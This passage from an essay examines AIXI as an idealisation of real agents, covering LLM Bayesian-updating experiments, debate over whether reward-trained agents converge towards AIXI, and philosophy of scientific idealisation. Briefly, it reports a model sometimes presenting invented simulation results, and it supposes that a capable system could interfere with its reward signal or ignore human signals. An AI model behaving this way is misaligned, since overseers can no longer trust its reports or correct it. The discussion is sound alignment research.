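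Without reasoning, every model ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points below an exact Bayesian's. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact posterior, and one of them, Gemma 4 31B, did as well as the exact Bayesian throughout. In a game of twenty questions about animals, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Reasoning alone failed in harder worlds, where no formula gives the posterior. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, correctly identified that a simulation was needed, but it couldn't run one and sometimes reported invented results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

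These results are the best evidence so far that working systems can do what AIXI does when it updates. The models also had to choose how much scratch work or simulation to do, a choice AIXI never faces. They didn't make it especially well, and often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of words. The protein experiments don't test how a model performs when the truth is missing from its hypotheses, because the prompt supplied every hypothesis, including the true one.

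Filbry and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities for related events were consistent. When they asked about the events in separate conversations, the models usually gave inconsistent answers in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30. AIXI has one history and one set of beliefs, whereas these models keep no common record from one conversation to the next.

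A model may also update its beliefs well but fail to use them. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities, but this didn't reliably improve their forecasts of what would happen next. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measured how closely models followed Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs during games. The models were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as the games went on, which makes the evidence for Bayesian behaviour weakest in long interactions.

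### Whether training leads towards AIXI

In July 2026, AIXI Labs announced that it expects agents that keep learning from reward over long periods to converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. It acknowledged that this claim needs more rigour, and that it is unsure what path such agents would take and how closely they would resemble AIXI. In the discussion that followed, one of its members called language models the best known approximation of AIXI, but said the organisation would, if anything, advise against training them to be more like AIXI.

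The experiments on trained networks support part of this claim, since training a network to predict varied data pushes it towards a Bayesian mixture, at least on typical sequences. But the claim is about agents that pursue reward, and nobody in these experiments trained a network to do that over a long life. Monte Carlo AIXI did pursue reward, but its designers built it to resemble AIXI, so it can't be evidence that other agents will come to resemble AIXI too.

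The commenter who objected that developers use reward as a signal also suggested the assistance game as a better model of what advanced AI does. In this game, an agent tries to help a person and must learn what they want from the signals they send. The commenter would find the convergence claim more convincing if someone could describe a series of agents, starting with ones trained like today's, each better at the assistance game than the last, until one suddenly ignores the signal as AIXI would, but nobody has produced such a series.

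Wyeth expects the gap between today's training and AIXI's situation to narrow. Developers want systems that work for weeks and learn as they go, and such systems would probably receive many rewards during a single task. The commenter would reply that developers will lengthen tasks this way only if rewards keep producing the behaviour they want. Both could be right for a while, since a system might respond to the reward signal as intended until it was capable enough to interfere with it.

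Inner alignment is another difficulty for the claim, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner is a prominent critic on this point. Wyeth answers that developers reward these systems across a wide range of tasks, and that networks are dangerous only because they generalise well. He asks why a new situation that could make a network abandon reward for some other goal wouldn't also ruin its abilities. One answer is that most abilities are useful for many goals, so a network's competence in new situations is only weak evidence about which goal it has kept.

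Another objection is that trained policies show no visible planning. This doesn't rule out convergence in behaviour, since Self-AIXI can approach AIXI's expected reward without a deep search. But it makes the claim harder to test, because researchers would have to infer planning from what a system does. They could check, for example, whether it gives up reward now for information that will increase its reward only much later.

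A trained system that grew far more powerful would still run on hardware that its actions could damage, among other systems of similar power. If it approached "some version of AIXI", that version might therefore have to be closer to reflective AIXI or the self-predicting agents than to standard AIXI.

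## When an idealised model is too unlike what it models

AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, which no real agent has, but that alone is no objection to it, because scientists use false models all the time. Astronomers can treat the Earth as a point when they calculate its orbit. The philosopher Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), defines idealisation as deliberately introducing distortion into a theory. Uskali Mäki (2020), also a philosopher of science, writes that science seems to have made great progress thanks to such distortions, or despite them.

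Demski and Garrabrant complain that AIXI differs from embedded agents in the respects they want to understand. They add that our best theories of rational agency generally separate the agent from the world as AIXI does, so the complaint applies to much more than AIXI. To judge it, we need a way to tell harmless distortions from harmful ones.

### When a false model is good enough

Weisberg describes three kinds of idealisation. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem to make it solvable, and expect to put the complications back as their methods improve. In minimalist idealisation, they keep only the factors that matter most to what they are explaining. In multiple-models idealisation, they use several models that contradict one another, as weather forecasters do, because each is good for something different. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that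 each kind has its own justification.

AIXI's defenders rely on more than one of these kinds of idealisation. Hutter treats AIXI as a Galilean idealisation when he calls it a gold standard for practical programs to aim at. Wyeth's modest stance is closer to minimalism, since he values AIXI for combining in one model general learning, irreversible mistakes and a channel for teaching.

A Galilean idealisation is safe if we can relax the false assumption gradually and the results carry over. The frictionless plane is the standard example. A block on a slope of angle $\theta$ accelerates at

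$$a=g\,(\sin\theta-\mu\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures the friction. On a 30-degree slope without friction, the block accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With $\mu=0.01$ the figure is about 4.8, and with $\mu=0.1$ it is about 4.1. The error shrinks in proportion to the friction, so the frictionless result is a good guide to a block on ice. It is a bad guide to a block on sandpaper, which may not slide at all.

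Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that this kind of check can be done by comparing the model with a more realistic one, even if that one is also idealised. It doesn't require a complete description of reality, which nobody has. How close the two models must be depends on the purpose. A stick figure is good enough for studying how someone's arms and legs swing, but useless for studying their facial expression.

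One example is the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them. The van der Waals equation corrects for both with two constants that differ from gas to gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the pressures they predict differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal law gives 50 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40. An ideal gas also never condenses, no matter how much you compress it, so the ideal law can't predict when a real gas will turn into liquid.

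Relaxing an assumption even slightly can change the result completely. A ball moving at a steady speed through a fluid with no viscosity meets no drag, but in a fluid with very low viscosity, such as air, it can meet considerable drag, which doesn't vanish as the viscosity approaches zero. Luo and Chua mention a similar case in general relativity, where energy changes discontinuously as the cosmological constant goes to zero.

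For minimalist idealisation, one should instead check whether the model leaves out only what is irrelevant to the question. According to Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, many philosophers consider a distortion harmless if correcting it would barely change the model's predictions. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, also want an account of why very different systems behave alike on a large scale, which would explain why the details don't matter. For example, imaginary particles that hop between the points of a triangular grid can reproduce the flow of a real fluid, even though real molecules move quite differently, because both conserve mass and momentum and, on a large scale, behave the same way in every direction. On a square grid the flow depends on direction and the model fails, so one can't assume that the details are irrelevant.

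In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice argues that scientists can justifiably use an idealised model to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class. A universality class is a group of systems that share their large-scale behaviour despite differing in detail.

Someone who uses a model to design something also needs it to rank the available options. Suppose an engineer has to choose between two sets of brakes using a model that ignores friction. Neither set would slow the car without friction, so the model rates them equally. The same model can predict very well how a puck slides across ice, but it doesn't help the engineer choose brakes.

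### AIXI on four questions

An idealisation can pass these tests for one question and fail them for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether AIXI is a good model of real agents in general. For four of the questions an embedded agent faces, the tests come out as follows:

| Question | Can we relax the false assumptions gradually? | Are the omissions irrelevant? | Does AIXI rank the real options? |
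|---|---|---|---|
| How should evidence shift belief? | Yes, if the agent can work out what its hypotheses predict | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| When should one explore? | Yes, if the agent plans far enough ahead | Yes, unless exploring can damage the agent | Yes, but the ranking can depend heavily on the prior |
| How should one reason about oneself? | Only for occasional interference | No | Only if they are among its outputs |
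| How should one spend limited computation? | No | No | No |

AIXI works best as a model of belief. Suppose a learner starts with a million equally weighted hypotheses but keeps only a thousand to save computation. The loss bound still holds for those thousand, and the learner's maximum shortfall relative to the best of them falls from about 20 bits to about 10. The learner loses any advantage the discarded hypotheses had, but this loss is small if the remaining ones include a good substitute.

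Luo and Chua describe a further check, whether a result still holds without the idealising assumption, and it supports AIXI here. Physicists long suspected that the singularities in their models of black holes came from assuming perfect symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then derived singularities without that assumption, in models of another kind. The loss bound also doesn't depend on AIXI's most extreme assumption, because the same proof works for a learner with only two hypotheses and the computing power of a pocket calculator. But the learner must be able to calculate how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, which the chemist with a year-long calculation could not do.

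Shortening the planning horizon has an abrupt effect on exploration. Suppose the earlier agent with two buttons has 100 steps left. Exploring is worthwhile for it only when more than four steps remain. If it plans only three steps ahead, it never explores and gives up an expected reward of 9.6. If it plans five steps ahead, it explores at once and does as well as an agent that plans to the end. Monte Carlo AIXI needed random exploration because its horizon was similarly too short.

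In the discussion under *The AIXI Perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth writes that statements about AIXI will, at best, hold for real systems only asymptotically, so he hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive changes by a constant factor. The loss bound survives such changes, but AIXI's decision about when to explore does not, because dividing a hypothesis's prior by a constant can stop AIXI from ever testing it. AIXI does at least compare actions that a real agent could take, such as pressing one button or the other.

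It is harder to extend AIXI by small steps to agents that reason about themselves. If something replaces AIXI's chosen action once in a thousand steps, AIXI has a 99% chance of getting through ten steps undisturbed, so treating it as free from interference is a good approximation. But adding a second AIXI to the world is not a comparably small change. Luo and Chua, citing Rice, warn that some assumptions are too entangled to correct one at a time. AIXI's assumptions are partly entangled in this way, because limiting its computing power shrinks its hypothesis space, and putting it inside the world removes the true world from that space.

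Standard AIXI leaves out the agent's place in the world, which is the subject of embedded agency. It therefore can't rank options such as rewriting its own registers, which the robot Rob had to do to win in Botworld. Theorists made progress by building other models, such as reflective AIXI for reasoning about equals and hardened AIXI for learning about interference. Weisberg would call this multiple-models idealisation.

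For computation, the ideal case gives no usable answer. Take again the program whose chance of missing the right move halves with each second of search, and which loses 0.05 points for every second it takes. On a computer $s$ times as fast, an amount of search that used to take $u$ seconds takes $u/s$ seconds, so the expected score is

$$1-2^{-u}-0.05\,\frac{u}{s}$$

The best value of $u$ is about 3.8 on the original computer, 13.8 on one that is a thousand times as fast and 23.7 on one that is a million times as fast. As the computer gets faster, the best $u$ grows without limit, the time the search takes shrinks towards zero and the score approaches 1. The ideal is therefore a good guide to how well a very fast computer will do. But the ideal is an endless search that takes no time, so nobody could use it to work out that the original computer should stop after about four seconds. Calculation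 takes AIXI no time, so it has no reason to prefer one calculation to another, just as the engineer has no reason to prefer one set of brakes to another on a frictionless road.

### Wyeth's standards for a useful theory

Wyeth proposes his own tests in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. One is whether the arbitrary choices in a theory's definitions affect its results. Turing's account of computation does extremely well by this standard, because the number of symbols its machines can write doesn't affect what they can compute. Solomonoff's theory of prediction also does well. AIXI does worse, since a bad choice of universal machine can ruin its behaviour, though Wyeth suspects that giving it long records of past interaction could make up for this.

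He also asks whether a theory has a continuous version, which improves a system through many tiny adjustments, because nearly all modern machine learning works that way. He regards the training of Transformers as a continuous version of Solomonoff's approach to prediction. He has trouble seeing how logical induction could have a continuous version, so he doubts that logical induction is a necessary step towards understanding real intelligent systems.

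Wyeth is also sceptical of theories that look for the best program for a given machine. They rank a designer's options, but the best program for one computer may not run on another. He makes this objection to both bounded optimality and Orseau and Ring's framework. He also sees drawbacks to generality. Markov decision processes, a standard framework in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future, are less general than AIXI but have probably been far more useful in practice.

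### Whether to expect a theory of bounded agents

Wyeth, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo whom Hutter advises, published *We are confused about agency* in February 2026. In it, he questions the hope that, if AIXI can't explain how to allocate limited computation, an equally clean theory can. The title is a common saying among researchers influenced by MIRI, who usually offer it as a reason to delay AI development until certain mathematical research is done. Wyeth is about 65% confident that the saying is wrong. Formal accounts of agency in fields such as statistics, economics and game theory share many concepts, and he thinks these probably include most of the ones we need.

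Wyeth compares agency to biological life. Life has general principles, such as evolution, and thermodynamics limits what any organism can do, but organisms solve their problems through many different mechanisms that no single formula covers. He expects agents to be similar. He admits that he is confused about many specific questions, such as what it would mean for a system to reliably let people correct it, and would rather work on the ones that matter for AI safety.

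Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who rejects the standard view of rational agents as maximisers of expected utility, replied that Wyeth had misread the saying. He took it to mean that expected-utility maximisation has enough anomalies to suggest that a much better paradigm remains to be found, not that the field has no paradigm. Physicists before Einstein could have pointed to many equations that used space and time to make accurate predictions, but they would still have been missing something fundamental. Ngo thinks researchers should treat the clearest anomalies as clues.

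Wyeth answered that expected-utility maximisation works quite well for ideal agents, but that he sees "no a priori reason to expect an elegant grand unified theory for bounded rationality". In his view, researchers might need different paradigms for different aspects of agency. In Weisberg's terms, Wyeth expects multiple-models idealisation to be permanent here. Ngo accepted that his own view of scientific progress had depended on there being a clean theory of bounded agents to discover, and said he hadn't seen this as their main disagreement before.

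Another commenter argued that flaws in one paradigm usually point to a better one, and not only in physics. The commenter added that the new theory should agree with the old one wherever the old one works, so a theory of agents with a resource limit $b$ should recover the theory of unlimited agents as $b$ grows, and is probably wrong if it doesn't. Wyeth replied that this shows what a clean theory of bounded agents would have to look like, but not that one exists. The commenter said the argument was never meant as a proof, and that he and Wyeth had different expectations.

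Wyeth is right about the logic, but the search example shows that the requirement does little to determine which rule to use. The rules $u=10+\log_2 s$ and $u=2\log_2 s$ both approach a perfect score as the computer gets faster, so both recover the ideal. On the original computer, where the best possible score is about 0.74, the first rule gives a ten-second search and a score of about 0.50, while the second gives no search and a score of 0.

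But the example also weakens Wyeth's objection that the best program depends on the hardware. The best amount of search depends on the computer's speed, yet one short formula gives it for every speed:

$$u^*=\log_2(13.9\,s)$$

The van der Waals equation likewise covers many gases, although chemists have to measure its two constants for each gas. A theory of bounded agents could be general in the same way, leaving the facts about each machine to be filled in. The formula above exists only because the example stipulates exactly how much each second of search helps. Wyeth doubts that anything similar holds for agents in general. He mentions intuitions from theoretical computer science that count against it but doesn't explain them.

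Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the developers of logical induction, used Wyeth's comparison with biology to argue against him. He granted that it might be the best analogy available, but pointed out that someone who didn't know about evolution, or about the networks through which genes regulate one another, would lack fundamental concepts for understanding life. Biologists before Darwin also had an extensive literature, and after Linnaeus classified the species, they might have thought they were no longer confused.

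Wyeth considered whether, by his own standard, he would have mistaken Lamarck's false theory of how species adapt for a well-developed one. He suspected that today's understanding of agency is more formal and complete than biology was in 1800. He also thought that any such confusion had been brief, because he took Lamarck to be Darwin's contemporary. In fact, Lamarck set out his theory in 1809, fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*, so a biologist could have held the mistaken view for most of a career.

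Benson-Tilsen also denied that irreducible complexity rules out deep understanding. A laptop's operating system has to deal with keyboards, screens and many other devices, and no theory will eliminate those details. But it is still built on principles, and is much easier to understand than the machine code compiled from it.

Wyeth said that existing fields could explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain biology, or perhaps a little worse. Benson-Tilsen called this a low bar and thought the two of them might not disagree about it after all. They agreed that meeting that bar would not be enough to align a superintelligence, but they disagreed about what to study next. Wyeth thought it was a strategic mistake to study minds in general when the aim is to understand something specific, such as trust. Benson-Tilsen replied that a mind may modify itself, so researchers have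 to understand minds well enough to know which of its features will last.

Wyeth makes an exception for Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who he thinks are tackling the general problem more or less directly. He considers them very good at it, wants them to continue, and says the correct number of researchers on this path "is not zero".
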